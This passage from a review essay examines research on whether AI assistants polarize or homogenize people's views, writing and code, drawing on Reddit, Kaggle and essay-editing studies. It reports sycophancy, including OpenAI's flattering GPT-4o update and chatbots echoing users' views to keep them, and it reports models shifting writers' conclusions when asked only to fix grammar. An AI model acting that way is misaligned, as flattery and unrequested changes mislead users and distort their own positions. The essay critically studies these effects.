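According to Hvylya, Burn-Murdoch argues that AI companies compete to provide accurate, objective tools and face liability for harmful content. Patterns of use give this argument some support. Gottfried and colleagues found that 38 percent of employed Americans use chatbots for tasks at work and about four in ten adults use them to find information, far more than use them for emotional support. Most people who don't use chatbots say possible inaccuracy is one reason.

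Companies have the strongest incentive to make an assistant reliable where customers can check its work. If an assistant writes a program that crashes, the customer notices and may switch to a competitor. If it tells a socialist and a conservative that each is right about taxation, neither has an obvious reason to complain. A company could therefore sell highly reliable work while its assistant repeated users' own views back to them on questions of value. This is consistent with Timoneda's audits, in which most models gave all users similar answers about climate change but gave different users different answers about abortion.

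The opposing view is that chatbots keep customers by agreeing with them. In *Designed to Agree*, Slachmuijlder (2026) calls reinforcing users' beliefs "a retention strategy" in most commercial chatbots. The essay draws on a list of 37 manipulative design patterns from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organization. One pattern is presenting information selectively to reinforce what users believe, but a list of possible designs can't show how common they are or whether they bring people back.

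Experimental results are more mixed. Cheng and colleagues found that people were more inclined to return to a chatbot that approved of their behaviour than to one that condemned it. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that making an already agreeable assistant more sycophantic didn't make people keener to use it again. Both results make sense if people dislike being contradicted but stop caring about extra agreement after a certain point. Companies would then gain little by adding sycophancy and might lose some users by removing it, so competition alone would tend to keep it near its present level.

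The two incentives can also conflict within one company. OpenAI released its overly flattering GPT-4o update because users liked it, but evidently decided within days that keeping it would do more harm than good.

Brady and Finkel expect advertising to tip the balance toward agreement, but this would require agreement to lengthen conversations. Eder and colleagues found only partial support for that. Supporters of a proposal exchanged more messages than opponents did with the assistant that argued for it, but opponents did not clearly exchange more messages than supporters with the assistant that argued against it. The researchers also ended every conversation after five minutes, and neither they nor Conlon and Schwardmann compared assistants funded by advertising with those funded by subscriptions.

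Advertising doesn't always divide an audience. It also paid for the television networks in Matthews's example, which had to show everyone the same programme and would have lost viewers by taking a side. An assistant that can't tell its users apart is in a similar position, and a balanced answer is its safest way to please both sides. This constraint weakens as the assistant remembers more about each user.

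## Changes observed in online debate, writing and code

Most of the experiments described so far took minutes, and the longest lasted a few weeks. Records of what people post, write and program cover years and show people using assistants for their own purposes. They can also capture effects that spread from one person to another, which experiments on separate individuals miss.

These changes are hard to attribute to AI assistants because people weren't randomly assigned to use them. Early adopters differ from other people. ChatGPT also became available to nearly everyone at once, on November 30, 2022, which leaves no obvious comparison group. That was three weeks after the US midterm elections, so a change in political debate that winter could have several causes.

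### Political debate on Reddit

In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) studied 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 authors on r/politics, the largest political forum on Reddit. The posts and comments dated from September 2022 to February 2023 and from the same months a year earlier. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT made the forum more polarized but also more civil.

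To score political slant, the researchers found phrases that Democrats or Republicans in Congress favoured in 2021, such as "gun violence" and "gas prices". They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative) based on its phrases, and classified commenters as liberal or conservative by their average score between June 1 and December 1, 2021. The measure is crude. At least half of all comments scored exactly 0, and when the researchers compared the scores with those of seven machine-learning classifiers, none explained even 0.1 percent of the variation.

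Wang and colleagues couldn't see who used ChatGPT, so they looked for longer comments, more passive verbs, more predictable wording and low scores from a program that estimates the probability that a person wrote a text. When they examined replies, they treated the 30 percent of comments with the lowest scores as AI-assisted. The program seems unreliable on this forum, because it gave the average comment only a 29 percent probability of being written by a person, even though nine of the twelve months in the sample predate ChatGPT.

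The table shows how slant changed after November 30 in each year, as calculated from the study's main regression. Positive numbers in the first two columns indicate moves toward the conservative end.

| Period | Liberal authors | Conservative authors | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22, before ChatGPT | +0.0029 | −0.0029 | −0.0058 |
| 2022–23, ChatGPT's first winter | −0.0001 | −0.0003 | −0.0002 |
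| Difference between the two years | −0.0030 | +0.0026 | +0.0056 |

The bottom row shows the reported polarization. Wang and colleagues calculate that a shift of this size would move a typical partisan comment into the most extreme 30 percent on its side. But the two sides barely moved in the winter when ChatGPT appeared. The gap between them had narrowed a year earlier and didn't narrow again, so the researchers acknowledge that they found a departure from the previous year's pattern, not an absolute divergence.

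The way the study sorted authors could explain the earlier narrowing. Someone who happened to use a few liberal phrases in autumn 2021 would count as a liberal, and their later comments would tend to score closer to the middle even if their opinions never changed. The sorting period ended on December 1, 2021, almost exactly where the study divides the earlier year into "before" and "after". The drift toward the middle would therefore appear in 2021–22 but not in 2022–23, when both halves came long after the sorting, and the difference between the years would look like polarization.

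The same explanation predicts a larger effect among less active authors, because an average of a few comments is less reliable, and the effect was nearly four times as large among them. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to heavier use of ChatGPT, but these authors' comments hardly changed in length during ChatGPT's first winter, and the detection program rated the comments slightly more human than in the autumn.

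To rule out the midterm elections as the cause of the gap, Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had appeared on election day, and the gap hardly changed. They also moved the assumed release date back by six months and by a year. Neither of these two tests should have shown an effect, but in both, the sides moved together by about as much as they had moved apart in the main analysis. The researchers take this as evidence that the forum wasn't already polarizing. However, the sorting problem would produce all three results. When the date moves back a year, for instance, the drift toward the middle falls in the supposed ChatGPT year instead of the comparison year, which reverses the result. Sorting authors by comments from before both years would be a fairer test.

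The proposed mechanism is that AI-assisted replies echo the post they answer. Compared with other replies, those labelled as AI-assisted moved further from their author's usual slant toward the slant of the post. Echoing would reinforce views among allies and soften disagreement between opponents, and Wang and colleagues found that the reinforcement was stronger.

Such echoing is plausible, since a user who pastes in a post and asks for a reply gives the model that post's framing. But the score counts phrases, so a reply that mentions "voter ID laws" to attack them still scores as conservative. Most replies contain few partisan phrases, and one that restates the post will seem more partisan even if its author's view is the same. Researchers could check this by running the program on comments written before ChatGPT's release and testing whether the ones it flags echo posts just as strongly.

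The fall in hostility is better supported, because hostility actually declined in ChatGPT's first winter. The decline was small, about 0.03 standard deviations. It was clearest among the most active authors, who showed little sign of using ChatGPT, and it also appeared in comments classified as human. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI-assisted comments changed how everyone on the forum wrote. The end of an election campaign could also have reduced hostility, and the tests with other dates examined slant but not hostility.

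Hostility also fell by nearly the same amount toward allies and opponents. Among conservatives, it fell by 0.0058 in replies to other conservatives and 0.0055 in replies to liberals. The forum became slightly more polite, but the difference between how people treated their own side and the other side hardly changed, so this is at most weak evidence of lower affective polarization.

The study also covers only ChatGPT's first three months, when its users were early adopters and the model was far less capable than current models. Wang and colleagues stress that they measured what people posted, not what they believed. The findings are a reason to investigate echoing in replies, but they don't establish that ChatGPT drove the two sides apart.

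### The lock-in hypothesis

Models learn from what people write, and people learn from models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this loop makes a population confident in a false belief and unable to correct it.

Their mathematical model has n people who are trying to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps making noisy measurements, and an AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result back. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinions, so they count the same evidence repeatedly. If a is the weight the AI gives each person's belief and b is the weight each person gives the AI's, the population locks in to a false estimate whenever

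n × a × b > 1

Suppose there are 100 people and both weights are 0.2. The product is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, so the population's confidence quadruples each time it passes to the AI and back. New measurements arrive at a steady rate, so they soon count for almost nothing by comparison, and everyone stays near the estimate that the early measurements happened to produce. If both weights are 0.05, the product is 0.25, so the confidence passed back shrinks each time and people eventually reach the truth.

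Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to trust each member of a large group less, so the condition may be harder to meet in a large population than it looks. If the AI gave the whole population only as much weight as one person, a would be 1/n, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves.

Qiu and colleagues argue that adapting an AI to each user would replace one echo chamber with many small ones. When the model is applied to a single user, n is 1, so lock-in requires a × b to exceed 1. The same kind of loop could therefore lead a whole society to share one error or individuals to settle on different errors, depending on whose beliefs the AI learns from.

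The researchers also simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1 Nano. Each simulated person held an opinion taken from a Reddit debate forum, such as whether falling populations are good for future generations. In every round, another copy of the model summarized everyone's opinions, and the simulated people revised their own after reading the summary. On all four topics, the group converged near one extreme. If the summary had been a simple average of the opinions, a group that started evenly divided would have converged in the middle. But the instructions described the summary's source as an expert and told the simulated people how much to trust it, so the simulation is weak evidence of whether real people would defer in this way.

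Qiu and colleagues studied real users through WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations that Bisbee and colleagues also used, which contains about 838,000 conversations from one year. Qiu's team extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with specific ideas grouped under broader ones. They counted diversity as high if two randomly chosen concepts were usually on distant branches. The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

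If the loop exists, diversity should fall over time, and it should fall faster after the site switches to a model trained on newer human data. The first prediction had mixed support, since diversity fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The second had stronger support. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three version switches with usable data. Results on other measures were similar for two of the switches but mixed for the third. Among the most active 1 percent of users, later versions were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two of these results were statistically significant, and neither was on the main measure.

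Qiu and colleagues call this "early-stage evidence" and say they don't know why diversity dropped. Their caution seems right. They had only three switches to study, all on one website, and a new version might attract different requests. A drop also wouldn't show that the new model had learned from its predecessor's influence on people. The measure mainly tracks which subjects people raise, so if everyone stopped discussing other moral questions and argued about abortion from opposite sides, measured diversity would fall even though people were still politically divided.

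### More similar writing

The evidence that people's writing has become more alike is stronger, because it comes from several kinds of text and from controlled tests. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) examined about 318,000 Reddit stories, 380,000 local news articles and 80,000 abstracts of computer science papers. They measured how much writing complexity varied between texts in each month, and found that this variation declined in all three collections after ChatGPT's release.

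Variation among the abstracts had already been declining, but the decline became nearly three times as steep. Estimated AI use also predicted later declines in variation among the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not among the news articles. The Reddit result used a 20-month lag, which is hard to interpret because the data end only two years after ChatGPT's release.

Sourati and colleagues then had three models polish texts that people had written before ChatGPT existed. Variation in complexity fell by 21 to 50 percent, depending on the model and the type of text. Since only the polishing had changed the texts, this supports the idea that AI caused at least some of the observed decline.

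Other studies fit this account. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) examined more than 37,000 papers on language technology and found that their style changed after ChatGPT's release in much the same ways as human passages change when a model edits them, including toward a narrower vocabulary. In a small pilot, readers found the edited passages easier to understand and more exciting. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that clues to an author's native language had grown weaker in research abstracts. Rewriting every abstract with one model weakened the clues further, but the paper describes this as an upper limit because authors use AI selectively in practice.

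Convergence isn't necessarily steady. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes research finding that some words associated with ChatGPT later became less common while others kept spreading, apparently because people edited and adapted.

### Does the meaning change too?

Sourati and colleagues found that polishing mostly preserved the content of a text. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) argue that AI also changes what people say. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Those who let it write much of the text were 68.9 percent more likely to stay neutral than people without AI. They also felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them.

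People who used the model lightly, for instance to look up information, wrote essays much like the control group's. But participants chose how heavily to use it, so the comparison between heavy users and the control group was not randomized. People with no strong opinion, or who didn't care about the task, may have been more willing to let the model write.

A second test avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, and compared the students' own revisions with revisions by three models given the same expert feedback. The models made larger changes than the students, and mostly in the same direction, even when told only to correct grammar, while the students' changes went in many directions. One student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku added "until we can implement them efficiently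 to truly reap their advantages", which turned the doubt into a qualified endorsement.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Sourati and colleagues measured similarity in overall content, which can stay very high even when one added clause changes a text's conclusion. Abdulhai and colleagues' measure can overstate changes in argument, because the numbers that represent a text also reflect its style. Their examples show that edits can change a writer's position, as Tsirtsis and colleagues also found, but they don't show how often people would accept such edits.

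Peer reviews offer some evidence from real use. Abdulhai and colleagues examined about 9,000 papers submitted to a major machine-learning conference in 2026, each with one review classified as human and one as AI-generated. The AI-generated reviews gave scores about a point higher and focused less on clarity and importance and more on whether others could reproduce or scale up the work. Differences between papers can't explain this, since both reviews covered the same paper. Reviewers who delegate their reviews to AI may have had different standards anyway. But if many of them use similar models, the field could gradually change what it rewards.

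### Similar code, different solutions

Programming offers a clearer test of whether similar expression means similar thinking. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) analysed 61,565 submissions made from 2019 to mid-2026 to 285 contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to solve the same data problem.

A simple example is the random seed, a number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. The value usually doesn't matter, and many programmers already chose 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among submissions with a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42 percent at ChatGPT's release to 91.9 percent by May 2026.

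Burtch then removed comments, hid the seeds, and compared submissions within each contest using two measures. The first compared the literal text of the code, such as names and commands. The second used a model trained to recognize what code is meant to do. In a test with artificial programs, the first measure grouped programs that used the same names, and the second grouped those that used the same method.

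The literal text of submissions became more alike. By mid-2026, the average distance between them was about 8 percent lower than if the earlier trend had continued. The change in approach was not statistically significant. That result alone is inconclusive, because the margin of error includes a decline as fast as the one in literal text. But a second measure, the number of independent ways the submissions differ, also fell for text and not for approach. The same pattern appeared among people who had competed before ChatGPT, so an influx of beginners can't explain it.

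There is one sign of some convergence in approach. In contests where more code comments appeared to be AI-written, submissions were more alike on both measures of distance, although the link was about half as strong for approach as for the other measure. Kaggle rewards people for beating others, so they have a reason to try something different. Burtch expects more convergence in routine programming, where nobody gains by being original.

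Burtch attributes the pattern to which choices people specify and which they leave to the assistant. A contestant might tell an assistant which algorithm to use but not how to load the data or which seed to set, and the assistant fills in those details the same way for everyone. Consistent with this, variable names and routines for loading and plotting data converged most, while the choice of machine-learning algorithm did not.

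These results limit the broader claim by Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, that AI is making people's language, perspectives and reasoning more alike. The claim about language has good support, but much of their evidence on perspectives and reasoning comes from short experiments or concerns how little the models' own answers vary. In one experiment, people who wrote with an assistant set up to favour or criticize social media moved toward its position. This would make a population more alike only if most people used the same assistant. They also say that the field lacks studies that follow people's reasoning over time. Burtch's study follows people's work over seven years, and in that setting the wording of solutions converged much more clearly than the ideas.

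### Why wording can converge while politics diverge

The distinction between what users specify and what they delegate also applies to political writing. Committed supporters and opponents of gun control who ask an assistant to improve their posts have already chosen their conclusions and delegate only the wording. If an election or a court ruling then pushes the two groups' opinions further apart, their writing styles will still become more alike.

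People with no settled view may also let the assistant choose the conclusion, as some heavy users in the essay experiment perhaps did. The model's default conclusion would then spread along with its style. Assistants could therefore make undecided people more alike while leaving people with firm opposing views as far apart as before. No study has tested this directly, but it would be consistent with both the neutral essays and the varied Kaggle solutions.

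Changes in style can also distort measures of political division. Sourati and colleagues found that AI polishing makes it harder to infer an author's political leaning from a text. If both camps adopt the same neutral vocabulary, polarization scores based on partisan phrases will fall even if nobody has changed their mind. The scores will rise if assistants instead repeat the partisan phrases of the posts they answer. Researchers need to compare the positions people defend, and preferably also survey what they believe.

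### Data that would separate the causes

Qiu and colleagues note that AI companies are well placed to provide better evidence, because they can randomize what users receive and follow them for longer. Companies often release a feature to some users first. For example, OpenAI initially gave its flattering GPT-4o update to a small group. If a company chose the early group at random and tracked both it and the other users for several months, an event such as an election would affect both groups equally, and any difference between them would come from the update.

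| Data | What it would help to separate |
|---|---|
| Records of which text an assistant wrote or edited | AI-assisted writing from writing that a detector wrongly flags |
| Random early access to a new model or memory feature | The assistant's effect from elections and other events |
| Repeated opinion surveys of the same users | Changes in belief from changes in wording |
| Random access for whole forums or towns | Effects on users from effects on the people around them |

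Researchers outside the companies could do part of this with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen volunteers, as Qiu and colleagues suggest. But randomizing individuals can miss effects on a society, because people without the feature still read what its users post. If polite AI-assisted comments made everyone on a forum more civil, as Wang and colleagues propose, people with and without the feature would be equally civil, and the experiment would wrongly find no effect. Comparing forums that have the feature with forums that don't could reveal the effect.
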